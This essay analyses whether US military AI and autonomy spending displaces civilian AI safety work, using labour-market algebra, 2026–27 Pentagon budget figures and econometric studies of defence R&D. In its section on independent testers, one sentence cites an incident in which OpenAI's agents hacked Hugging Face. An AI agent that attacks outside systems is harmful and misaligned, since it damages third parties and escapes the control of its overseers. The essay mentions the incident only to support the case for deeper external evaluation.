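# Does Military AI Spending Crowd Out Civilian AI Safety Work? The Economic Evidence

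## What would crowding out mean here, and how could it happen?

Military AI spending is what governments spend on AI for their armed forces, including research, software, autonomous weapons, data centres and staff. Civilian AI safety work is the effort outside the military to find out what AI systems can do, how they fail and how people could misuse them, and to reduce the dangers. Both need people who understand large AI models and the same kinds of chip to run them, and where the state pays for safety work, both draw on the same public budget. Military programmes are growing fast and most civilian testing bodies are small, so defence ministries may be taking resources that the testers need. Military spending could also help civilian safety work, since military research money helped to produce the computer and the internet, and civilians have benefited from both.

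Crowding out happens when extra spending on one activity reduces another because the two use the same scarce inputs or the same budget. Crowding in happens when the extra spending increases the other activity, for example because two programmes share a laboratory or because one trains people whom the other later hires. Most of the literature on these effects concerns a related question, whether government research money displaces research that firms would have paid for themselves. In *Heart of Darkness*, David and Hall (2000) knew of more than 50 econometric papers on that question, many with flatly contradictory results. They thought this was partly because economists had done too little to sort out the channels through which one kind of spending could affect the other, so this section sets out the channels before looking at any numbers.

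### Who does the work

Civilian AI safety capacity means the people, computing power, money and model access available outside the military for finding and reducing dangers from AI systems. Computing power, or compute, covers the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train, run and test AI models. Model access is permission to examine a model closely, which usually only its developer can give.

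Four kinds of organisation hold this capacity. Governments run AI safety or security institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which test advanced models and research their risks. These institutes mainly do evaluation, which means testing an AI system to learn what it can do and how it behaves, including under attack. Evaluation is part of assurance, the broader work of gathering evidence that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use.

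AI companies have their own safety teams. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counts roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It also points out that nobody defined who counts as safety staff. University groups study how models work and how to attack and defend them, and they teach students whom other employers want to hire.

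Independent testers, many of them non-profits, are another part of the field. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in Berkeley, which had 35 staff in August 2026, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story. These testers are in demand. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators.

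Headcount alone is a poor measure of what these organisations can do, because five skilled evaluators with access and no financial stake in the findings are worth more to the public than twenty who lack access or have a stake. Outside evaluators used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, itself a testing organisation, proposes placing evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that also asks for this, on the condition that AI companies do not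 own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.

The definition of crowding out also depends on what counts as civilian work. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (September 2026), the researcher Joe Benton explained why he was joining METR. Because both employers are civilian, his move didn't change the total number of civilian specialists. Had he gone to a weapons laboratory, civilian capacity would have fallen by one person, at least until somebody replaced him, even if his new job was making weapons safer.

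### Compared with what?

Military spending crowds out civilian safety work if there would have been more safety work had the military spent less. Nobody can observe that counterfactual directly, and comparing a large defence budget with a small safety budget provides no evidence either way. The safety budget might be small because legislators never wanted a bigger one, and it might have been just as small if the country had no army.

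Trends over time can mislead in the same way. Suppose a safety institute grows from 100 staff to 120 while the defence ministry doubles its AI programme. If the institute would have reached 150 without the military expansion, the expansion has crowded out 30 staff even though the institute grew. Now suppose the institute shrinks from 100 to 80 during the same expansion because a new minister has lost interest in the subject and would have cut it anyway. This isn't crowding out, because the military expansion didn't cause the cut.

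Other things besides military spending affect civilian safety work, which makes it harder to guess what would have happened without that spending. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, which would increase demand for auditors. That demand could hide a loss of civilian safety work to defence, or it could raise pay and cause a shortage that people wrongly blame on defence. An alarming incident could also raise military and civilian budgets together, even if neither increase caused the other. Economists who study defence research therefore look for changes in military spending that have an outside cause. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) uses shifts that followed wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government.

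Few people in this literature consider whether displacement would be a bad thing, but David and Hall did. The usual case for worry rests on spillovers, meaning benefits or harms that reach people who were not party to the spending. Research tends to help people who never paid for it, so private firms do too little of it, and displacing any of it makes matters worse. David and Hall pointed out exceptions, in which firms racing for the same prize do too much of the same research and losing some of it might do society little harm. They found much more theory than evidence for such cases.

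In AI, the harm from crowding out depends a good deal on which civilian projects shrink. Safety research fits the usual case well, because a published method for catching a dangerous model helps everyone who might have encountered that model. Commercial work to release a product a few weeks before a rival fits the exception. If a defence ministry hired only people doing that kind of commercial work, the public might lose little.

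### Four ways to lose capacity

Pay is the most direct route. When a defence ministry or its contractors offer jobs to specialists who are in short supply, other employers have to match the offers or lose people, and some safety projects become unaffordable. David and Hall call this first-order crowding out, and it requires no ill will or political choice. It affects even organisations with no ties to the government, and on this basis Goolsbee (1998) argues in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that federal research money crowds out private invention.

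Compute can run short in the same way. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so in the short run a large military order must either raise the price of computing time or lengthen the queue for it. A safety group that rents its compute can then run fewer experiments for the same money. David and Hall left equipment out of their model because they assumed that laboratories spend a roughly fixed amount on it per researcher. That assumption fits AI poorly, because one evaluator may run a handful of cheap tests or many thousands of expensive ones.

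Military and civilian programmes compete for public money through politics rather than prices. If a finance ministry fixes its total budget, or its budget for science and technology, an extra pound for military AI has to come from something else, and a young civilian institute with few defenders is easy to cut. But governments do not always fix the total. *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, a chapter on US research budgets, forecast that more defence research would most likely lead to more spending on other government research, perhaps after a few years' delay. The same chapter warned of a serious bottleneck in trained scientists and engineers if other research spending also kept growing. A civilian agency could therefore receive more money because of a military build-up and still be unable to hire.

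In the last route, headcounts and budgets stay the same, but civilians learn less from the research. A university group that used to publish its methods for attacking language models might take a defence contract and stop publishing, or keep publishing but turn to problems that only an army has. Moretti and colleagues note that sceptics of defence research have long made this argument about secrecy. The loss can also happen gradually. David and Hall observe that laboratories and universities settle into particular lines of research and train students to follow them, so today's mix of funding shapes what the next generation knows how to do. A doctoral student who spends five years on target recognition would need time to become an expert on deceptive chatbots.

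### Four ways to gain it

Research has large fixed costs, and some of them pay for things that both military and civilian projects can use. If a defence programme pays for a secure testing facility, or for the months a scientist needs to master a technique, a civilian project that could never have covered those costs alone may become worth doing. This depends on civilians having access. If a facility admits only people with security clearance, only military projects share its costs.

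Training takes longer to have an effect. Defence demand raises pay and creates jobs, which draws more people into the field, and some of them later move to civilian work. David and Hall describe this happening in earlier booms. The Apollo programme and the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme drove the salaries of scientists and engineers too high, and salaries then fell, but the people who had trained in the meantime kept their skills, and civilian employers could hire them for years afterwards. Civilian research jobs therefore rise just as defence jobs fall. In yearly statistics this looks like two sectors competing for a fixed number of researchers, even though the boom had increased the number available to both.

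Military buyers may also order testing, because an officer who has to rely on an AI system has strong reasons to ask how often it fails and whether an enemy can trick it. These orders can support testing firms, tools and standards that civilian customers then use. David and Hall argue that when a government commits to a technology, firms expect a better return on their own work in that field and start investing before any order arrives.

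Published knowledge is the remaining route. If defence researchers release a test suite or a technique for detecting hidden behaviour, every civilian tester gets it free. Outsiders need some expertise of their own to use such results, which gives them a reason to build it. But a company that expects the ministry to solve a problem may drop its own long-term project on it and wait. David and Hall list this kind of free-riding among the ways public research can reduce private research.

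The kind of work the money buys matters as much as the amount. David and Hall separate contract research, which a public agency commissions for its own mission, from grants for open-ended research. In their model, shifting a fixed government budget from contracts towards grants always raises the number of private researchers, because it adds to common knowledge without adding to the government's demand for staff. Two defence ministries may report the same spending even if one funds open research on model reliability and the other buys a classified targeting system.

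### A small model of the labour market

Simple algebra shows how large the pay channel's effect could be. Suppose a pool of specialists are interchangeable and all earn the same. Defence employers employ a share *s* of them, and civilian employers employ the rest, 1 − *s*. Defence then adds new posts equal to a share *m* of the whole pool and fills them at whatever the market rate becomes. Pay rises by a proportion *x* as a result.

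Two groups react to higher pay, and an elasticity describes each reaction. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. The supply elasticity, *e*, is the percentage growth in the number of specialists when pay rises by 1%, so newcomers amount to *e*·*x* of the original pool. The elasticity of civilian demand, *d*, is the percentage by which civilian employers cut their posts when pay rises by 1%, written as a positive number. They hold 1 − *s* of the pool, so their cuts free (1 − *s*)·*d*·*x* of it. Between them, the newcomers and the freed staff have to fill the new defence posts:

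*m* = *e*·*x* + (1 − *s*)·*d*·*x*

Rearranging gives the rise in pay:

*x* = *m* / (*e* + (1 − *s*)·*d*)

Dividing the civilian cuts by *m* gives the number of civilian jobs that each defence hire displaces:

(1 − *s*)·*d* / (*e* + (1 − *s*)·*d*)

That last expression does not depend on the size of the military programme, *m*. A bigger programme raises pay by more, but the civilian loss per military hire depends only on how strongly higher pay draws people into the field and how strongly it reduces civilian hiring.

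Suppose there are 10,000 specialists, of whom 1,000 work in defence (*s* = 10%). Defence adds 500 posts (*m* = 5%), and civilian employers cut staff by 1% for each 1% rise in pay (*d* = 1). These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for AI safety.

| Supply elasticity (*e*) | Rise in pay | Newcomers | Civilian jobs lost | Civilian jobs lost per defence hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
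| 0 (nobody can enter) | 5.6% | 0 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 179 | 321 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 345 | 155 | 0.31 |

With no newcomers, crowding out is complete, and every defence hire means one fewer civilian job. With *e* = 0.5, about two civilian jobs are lost for every three defence hires, and with *e* = 2, a little under one is lost for every three.

Many safety employers have a fixed cash budget, either a grant or a line in a department's accounts. The number of staff they can employ is that budget divided by the going rate of pay, so when pay rises by 3.6%, they can keep about 96.6% of their staff. An institute of 100 people would lose three or four. If pay rises by 1.7%, it would lose one or two. The percentage of staff lost roughly equals the percentage rise in pay, which is what *d* = 1 means, so the table covers the case where every civilian employer has a fixed payroll.

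Large AI companies, by contrast, can raise pay to keep their staff, which makes civilian demand as a whole less elastic. If *d* is 0.3 and *e* stays at 0.5, each defence hire displaces only 0.35 civilian jobs, but pay has to rise by 6.5%, and the institute on a fixed budget loses about 6% of its staff. More of the adjustment falls on poorer employers when richer ones keep their staff. An average for the whole civilian sector would miss these losses, which one would expect to find at safety institutes, universities and non-profits.

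In the same case, spending is a misleading measure of crowding out. At *d* = 0.3, civilian employers have about 2% fewer specialists but pay each one 6.5% more, so their total wage bill rises by more than 4%. Measured by spending alone, this would look like crowding in. David and Hall reach the same result in a slightly different model, where the government sets a budget instead of a number of posts and the supply of researchers is fixed. The number of private researchers then always falls, while private research spending may rise or fall depending on how sharply pay responds.

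To add crowding in to the model, suppose each defence hire also creates *k* new civilian jobs at the old rate of pay, for example through demand for assurance. Competition for specialists to fill those jobs pushes pay up further. By the same steps as before, civilian employment rises overall only if *k*·*e* is larger than (1 − *s*)·*d*. In the example with *d* = 1, each defence hire would have to create more than 1.8 civilian jobs when *e* = 0.5, but only 0.45 when *e* = 2. When supply is completely fixed, no value of *k* is large enough, because there is nobody to take the jobs. In David and Hall's model too, the number of private researchers falls if the total number of researchers cannot grow, even with helpful spillovers from government research. Those who remain may get more done, a benefit that a count of jobs leaves out.

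Once supply can respond, crowding in becomes possible in their model as well. Using pay estimates from Goolsbee, they calculated that this would require a supply elasticity more than about nine times the government's share of all research workers, or above about 0.9 if that share is 10%. They called these calculations conjectural, and the figure comes from US research in general, but it shows how much the outcome depends on *e*.

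### Which specialists, and how soon?

The answer depends on how broadly the market is defined. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 519,000 people in the United States who build AI systems as of March 2026. Older definitions of the AI workforce gave larger figures because they included people who only use AI tools in other jobs. The 500 defence hires in the example are about 0.1% of CSET's total, and they raise pay by 0.07% if *e* is 0.5 and *s* is still 10%. If the pool is instead 2,000 specialists in testing the most advanced models, the same 500 hires are a quarter of it and the formula gives a pay rise of 18%. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so the 18% indicates only that the effect would be serious, not its exact size. Five hundred people is also more than fourteen times the staff of METR.

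Defining the market more narrowly also makes supply less elastic, because fewer people can move into a narrow field than a broad one without retraining. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* gives the example of physicists who could not find work in physics and took their mathematics into finance. The report says short-run supply will be relatively inelastic where changing fields takes serious retooling. David and Hall likewise thought that studies of a single technical area come closest to the assumption of a fixed supply.

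It is not obvious which labour market is the right one to consider for AI safety. A good software engineer can probably learn to run standard evaluations fairly quickly. Designing a test that a model cannot recognise as a test is harder, and few people have done it. It makes sense to treat these two kinds of work as separate markets, with some people moving between them. Heavy defence hiring of ordinary engineers might then have little effect on safety work, while a modest programme aimed at the few experienced evaluators could hurt it badly.

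Time matters as much as breadth, because the number of trained people is nearly fixed in the short run, while in the long run students and career-changers respond to pay. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes what happens in between, using the founding of NASA in 1958 as an example of a sudden jump in demand. An engineering degree takes about four years, so at first no new engineers can arrive, pay jumps, and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts students, who graduate together four years later. Pay then drops, and people start to talk of a glut. Enrolment falls, and the cycle repeats on a slightly smaller scale. Economists call this the cobweb model, after the shape it traces on a graph of supply and demand. Kuehn and Salzman add that pay jumps early on partly because firms cannot easily find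 substitutes for engineering skills.

Students seem to forecast demand better than the cobweb model assumes. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found that enrolment in US engineering is highly sensitive to career prospects, and that students consider future demand instead of reacting only to current salaries. This makes the long-run response strong and the cycles gentler. In petroleum engineering, starting salaries rose sharply in the early 2000s as oil prices climbed and a generation of engineers retired. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* reports that US universities produced four times as many petroleum graduates in 2013 as in 2003. But that increase took ten years, and it came mostly from people taking degrees in an established subject. According to the National Academies report, the lags are much longer for people with doctorates, some of whom spend additional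 years in temporary research posts before entering the regular job market.

Immigration adds workers faster. The National Academy of Engineering puts the delay at no more than a year, the time it takes to apply in the annual visa round. *Recruitment of foreigners* (2015) simulated what would have happened if US firms had been unable to hire more foreign computer scientists than they could in 1994. By 2004, pay in the field would have been 2.8% to 3.8% higher and total employment 3.8% to 9.0% lower. In the model, easier immigration raises *e*, so a government that expands military AI while tightening visas is likely to see more displacement per hire than one that only expands military AI.

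People can also enter AI safety quickly. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded fellowships and residencies for people from outside the usual pipeline, most of which require neither a doctorate nor machine learning publications. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* examines projects from four such programs (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp). These programs should allow the supply of junior researchers to respond in months, if there are enough places and senior supervisors.

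Senior people look like the tighter limit. In the summer of 2026, METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, and its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money it needed but was short of people, 金融界 reported. This doesn't show that defence caused the shortage, since commercial AI companies compete for the same staff. But it suggests that, for experienced evaluators over a year or two, the upper rows of the table are a better guide than the bottom one. The National Academies report describes another way employers adjust to such shortages, which is to hire less qualified people, so an institute could fill every post it advertises and still test models less well than before.

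## How large is military AI spending beside AI safety work and the AI industry?

Experienced AI evaluators are scarce, and the armed forces or the AI companies could be outbidding safety organisations for them. Comparing their spending gives a first idea of which is the bigger competitor. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion, much of it on AI data centres. Spending on civilian safety work is far smaller than either. All three amounts are rough, and the military figure is especially easy to misread.

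### What the American figures cover

US budget figures come from different stages of the budget process. A request is what an administration asks for, an authorisation is what Congress permits in law, and only an appropriation by Congress gives a department money to spend. Most of the large figures cited for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, are requests.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Label |
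|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous systems, or "AI and autonomy" |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |

The two 2027 figures total $113.1 billion, more than sixty times the 2025 amount. Most of that apparent growth comes from changes in what the Pentagon counted and how many years the figures cover.

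The 2025 figure covers AI alone. The 2026 figure is for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, so it can include airframes, motors and warheads. The first 2027 figure adds joint command and control, the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that $46 billion of the $58.5 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal" that would take several years to build. DefenseScoop also describes a request for nearly $30 billion for AI supercomputers and their infrastructure, which may overlap with the $46 billion.

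The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is a Pentagon unit that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It received $225.9 million in 2026. Nearly all of its 2027 request is for a programme called Drone Dominance. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, breaks the programme down as follows:

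| Part of Drone Dominance | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supply sites, containers and transport | $13.5 billion |
| Software and controls that let systems work together | $4.5 billion |
| Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep | $4.3 billion |
| Total | $53.6 billion |

Only the $4.5 billion for software and controls, about 8% of the total, appears to fund work that would compete directly with AI safety research for specialists. Some of the rest also pays for software, such as the software in interceptors that find their own targets, but much of it buys hardware, leases and logistics.

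Even the drone figures for 2026 and 2027 aren't directly comparable. The Pentagon's 2026 request listed $3.1 billion for defence against drones separately from the $13.4 billion for drones, while the 2027 Drone Dominance figure includes both. Drone and counter-drone requests together were about four and a half times as large in 2027, at about $74.6 billion compared with $16.5 billion in 2026, though the 2027 total also includes some munitions and money for later years.

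The accounting category can mislead too. DAWG's money sits in research and development accounts, but the unit can also buy equipment with it. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon budget official, defended this to DefenseScoop by saying that drone designs change within weeks, so the military doesn't want to buy one fixed model for years. Anyone who used the research accounts to measure demand for scientists would therefore overstate it, because they would be including a lot of drone purchases.

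Official AI totals also omit some spending. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that military commands buy most of their planning software with money from operations and maintenance accounts, where it competes with training and repairs. His company, Onebrief, sells such software and would gain from the dedicated funding he wants. But his description of the accounts is a good reason not to treat any headline figure as a complete measure of military AI spending.

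### Where the 2027 money stands

The administration sought $1.1 trillion of its $1.45 trillion defence request through the ordinary annual bills and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The reconciliation request included all $46 billion for AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion of DAWG's $54.6 billion, a total of $99.6 billion, or 88% of the $113.1 billion for AI and drones. That leaves at most $13.5 billion in the ordinary budget, which is close to the 2026 figure, though the two cover different things.

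Much of this money was also meant to be spent over several years. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*) that DAWG's reconciliation money would cover five years. He thought the Pentagon could ask for $10 billion for the first year and "not really change their plan at all".

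Congress has not passed the $350 billion. The reconciliation law it passed in June 2026 gave $70 billion to immigration enforcement and border security and nothing to defence, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. Another reconciliation bill would first need a budget resolution for 2027. By August, three of the four congressional defence committees had released bills without the extra money, and Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) listed DAWG first among the biggest losses. Republicans were then working on a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions and meet other needs from the war with Iran.

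The prospects had worsened by November. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was out of time for reconciliation and expected a final defence total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

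If the reconciliation request fails, Congress may still approve some of the money through the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the request into that budget and includes an extra $3 billion for DAWG. If Congress also approves the roughly $1 billion in DAWG's ordinary request, the unit would get about $4 billion. That is 7% of what the administration wanted, but nearly 18 times what DAWG received in 2026.

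The ordinary bill isn't law either. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version in June by 34 votes to 27, MeriTalk reported. In September Congress passed a stopgap to fund the department until 11 December, according to Breaking Defense (2026). On 8 December the committee announced a proposal with full-year money for two other spending bills, but not for the main defence bill (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The proposal would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026).

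Stopgap funding bills continue money for ordinary programmes but not reconciliation money, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes. Without reconciliation money, the new AI infrastructure would have little funding. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* found that one $4.2 billion budget line for it depended entirely on reconciliation and had received nothing in 2025 or 2026.

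Money can take a long time to reach the market even after Congress provides it. The Senate committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after the law passed. Specialists and chip sellers respond to job offers and orders, or to a firm expectation of them, so the $113.1 billion request greatly overstates the demand they faced in 2026.

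### How big is civilian safety work?

There is no official census of AI safety staff. The Olson count is 373 people at four leading AI companies, about 3% of their combined workforce. One company's figure may include staff who block abusive users, while another's includes only researchers. The count also leaves out universities, state institutes and non-profits.

Spending on AI safety is harder to count than the people working on it. A company's safety team shares chips, offices and managers with product teams, so its cost depends on how the company divides those expenses. Philanthropic grants are easier to trace, but they pay the salaries of people at non-profits and universities, so adding them to an estimate based on staff would count the same work twice. Adding a state institute's budget would do the same.

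A generous guess is that 2,000 people work on AI safety worldwide, more than five times the number in the four-company count. If each costs $1 million a year including compute and overheads, about twice the top salary METR was advertising in 2026, the total is $2 billion a year. Groups that train or test large models could spend much more on compute, but even three times that total would be less than half of the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems.

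The gap is even wider in government spending. Chaudhry (2025), in *AI-Military Integration Under President Trump*, estimated that defence gets 20 to 50 times as much US government AI money as other sectors, "depending on how you do the math". He gave the range in a five-minute talk without showing the calculation. The range compares defence with civilian AI of every kind, so the ratio of defence to safety work alone must be higher.

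### The AI industry is larger than both

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The sum is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. This total includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but omits researchers' salaries and other companies' spending, so it is a reasonable guide to the scale of commercial demand.

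The comparison with defence depends heavily on which military figure one chooses. The table uses the $2 billion guess for safety. Its third row assumes the Pentagon would spend the $99.6 billion of reconciliation money evenly over five years. The last row adds the Senate's $3 billion for DAWG to the largest amount the ordinary request could contain.

| Measure of US military AI and autonomy | Amount | Four companies' spending as a multiple of it | Military amount as a multiple of safety |
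|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 request | $13.4 billion | 55 | 7 |
| 2027 request, all in one year | $113.1 billion | 6.5 | 57 |
| 2027 request, reconciliation money over five years | about $33 billion | 22 | 17 |
| 2027 without reconciliation, plus the Senate's $3 billion | up to $16.5 billion | at least 45 | up to 8 |

The second row is the worst measure of a single year's demand, although headlines use its figures most often. On the more realistic measures, the four companies spend at least twenty times as much as the US military does on AI and autonomy, and the military spends several times as much as the whole civilian safety field.

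### Does commercial demand set the price?

Ratios like these support an argument against worrying about crowding out. If technology companies buy most of the chips and hire most of the specialists, they determine what both cost, and a safety institute would pay almost the same prices even if the Pentagon bought nothing.

The argument is strong for compute. The four companies' planned spending rose by up to $330 billion in one year, about seven times the Pentagon's entire multi-year request for AI infrastructure. The pay formula from the labour-market model gives a rough estimate of the effect on prices. If each 1% rise in price increases supply by 0.5% and reduces other buyers' purchases by 1%, extra military demand of $46 billion in one year, about 6% of the companies' spending, would raise prices by about 4%. The same demand spread over five years would raise prices by less than 1%. These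 elasticities are illustrative, and supply may respond less over a few months. Still, a military programme would have to be much larger to rival the commercial build-out.

A military order raises prices just as much as a commercial order of the same size, but a large commercial sector changes which jobs are lost. In the earlier example, 500 defence hires displace 321 civilian jobs. CSET counted 519,000 people building AI systems in the United States. If 2,000 of them worked on safety, and all civilian employers cut staff in the same proportion, only about one of the 321 lost jobs would be in safety.

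That result depends on specialists being interchangeable. If only those 2,000 safety specialists could fill the 500 posts, nearly all of the displaced jobs would be in safety. Commercial spending on data centres would not reduce that loss, because electricians and chip designers cannot replace safety evaluators. The size of the AI industry is therefore little guide to the effect on talent without evidence of how easily people move between jobs.

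### Where defence could still matter

Workers with security clearance, the government's permission to handle secrets, make up one such narrow market. The Department of War asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", more than the $2 billion guess for all civilian safety work. It classified the details, so many of the people who work on it would presumably need clearance. A civilian institute that tests whether models can help someone build a weapon may need cleared specialists too, and a company's extra spending on data centres does not increase the number of these specialists.

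University groups that rely on government grants don't compete with Amazon for that money, so their funding depends on how agencies divide it. If Chaudhry's range is even roughly right, defence has far more influence over publicly funded AI research than its share of the whole AI economy would suggest. Defence funding could pull academics towards military problems without noticeably changing chip prices.

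A larger military AI budget doesn't always mean more money for researchers. MeriTalk reports that the Army's 2027 budget request would cut science and technology funding from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion, even as the Army puts more emphasis on drones. If military AI spending grows while research funding falls, the military would compete less for scientists than the size of its budget would indicate, and it would also train fewer of them.

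When military AI needs more money, other weapons programmes are in line to lose funding before civilian programmes are. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that without reconciliation the department might have to make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons", meaning its most advanced and expensive systems, to pay for cheap autonomous ones. Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, expected politics to favour the exquisite weapons, because established weapons factories employ many voters and DAWG's programmes employ few. Under such a trade-off, the money for drones would come from fighter jets or missiles, and a civilian safety institute would lose nothing directly.

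## Has past defence research spending displaced civilian research?

The 2026 and 2027 budgets are too recent to show how military AI spending affects civilian research, but economists have studied the effects of earlier military spending. They have estimated how firms' own research spending changes when the government funds more defence research, and most recent studies find that it rises. But these studies cover whole industries, regions or countries, and they mainly measure money rather than people, so they are hard to apply to a field as small as AI safety.

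The older studies, which David, Hall and Toole reviewed in 2000, contradict one another. They had difficulty measuring the effect of public research money because governments choose where it goes. If a government supports struggling industries, private research will be falling where public money is rising, and the money will seem to have caused the fall. If it supports industries that are already booming, a subsidy will seem to increase private research even if it has no effect.

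### Using wars to separate cause from effect

Moretti and colleagues tested whether firms in an industry spent more or less of their own money on research and development (R&D) in the year after government funding for that industry's R&D rose. They looked for changes in public funding that were unrelated to how well the industry was doing. Their main dataset covers 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009, and records the R&D that firms carried out in each industry and who paid for it.

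To answer this, they used an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that separates the effect of spending from the reasons for it. They predicted each industry's defence R&D funding by multiplying the country's total defence R&D budget by the industry's usual share. Suppose aerospace usually gets 40% of the money and textiles 0.1%. If a terrorist attack leads the government to add $1 billion, the predicted increase is $400 million for aerospace and $1 million for textiles, whatever the ministry actually gives them. The prediction therefore excludes any extra money the ministry gives an industry because of how it has fared recently.

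Most countries in the dataset have no figures for defence R&D by industry. Moretti and colleagues estimated them from American and French industry shares for the year before, giving more weight to whichever of the two had patents more like those of the country in question. This also made a country's own industrial policy less likely to influence the prediction.

When predicted defence R&D rose by 10%, government-funded R&D in the industry rose by about 1% and private R&D by about 0.5%. If the rise in government-funded R&D caused the rise in private R&D, the elasticity is about 0.5, meaning that a 1% rise in government-funded R&D raises private R&D by about 0.5%. The calculation controls for permanent differences between countries in each industry, worldwide changes in each industry, and a steady trend in each country.

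This method is valid only if predicted defence R&D has a real effect on public funding. It did, but the usual test statistic was only between 10 and 15 in the main versions, and economists commonly want at least 10.

The prediction must also affect private R&D only by changing government-funded R&D. Nobody can prove that this is true, and it could easily be false. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an aircraft maker could expect to sell more military planes, so it might have spent more on research even without an R&D contract. A new right-wing government might increase the defence budget and cut business taxes in the same year, and the tax cut could itself change private R&D.

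Moretti and colleagues checked for both problems. Their estimate changed little when they accounted for business taxes, the party in power, later industry output and military spending on things other than R&D. They also ran a placebo test. If expected sales explained the result, military purchases and pay outside R&D should also predict private R&D, but they did not. Moretti and colleagues still say they cannot completely rule out that expected demand played a role.

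### How much private research followed?

The study's preferred elasticity is 0.518, so 10% more government-funded R&D leads to about 5% more private R&D a year later. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the result is good evidence against displacement on average but leaves the size of the gain uncertain. A simple correlation without the instrument gives an effect roughly a third as large, possibly because governments tend to support industries in trouble.

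The estimate also depends on technical choices. Moretti and colleagues reported in their 2019 draft that 10% more public funding produced 4.3% more private R&D, but put the increase at 5% to 6% in the version published in 2025. Allowing each country's trend to curve, instead of assuming a straight line, would raise the preferred estimate to about 7.8% (an elasticity of 0.78).

US aerospace in 2002 illustrates the result. The government funded $4,306 million of the industry's R&D, of which $3,026 million, or 70%, was for defence. Multiplying 70% by the elasticity gives 36%, and 36% of the industry's $5,349 million of private R&D is $1,948 million. On this estimate, each dollar of defence R&D led to about 64 cents of additional private R&D.

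This calculation stretches the evidence because it applies an average across many industries to one that depends unusually heavily on defence, and because it involves removing 70% of public funding at once. Applying the elasticity as a compound rate, as is more usual for large changes, gives about $2.5 billion.

A second dataset covers about 12,500 French firms that did research between 1980 and 2015, and the analysis compares each firm with itself before and after its public funding changed. A 10% rise in a firm's R&D subsidies increased its own R&D spending by 1.2% the next year, or about €0.85 for each extra euro of subsidy at average levels. This result is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than usual.

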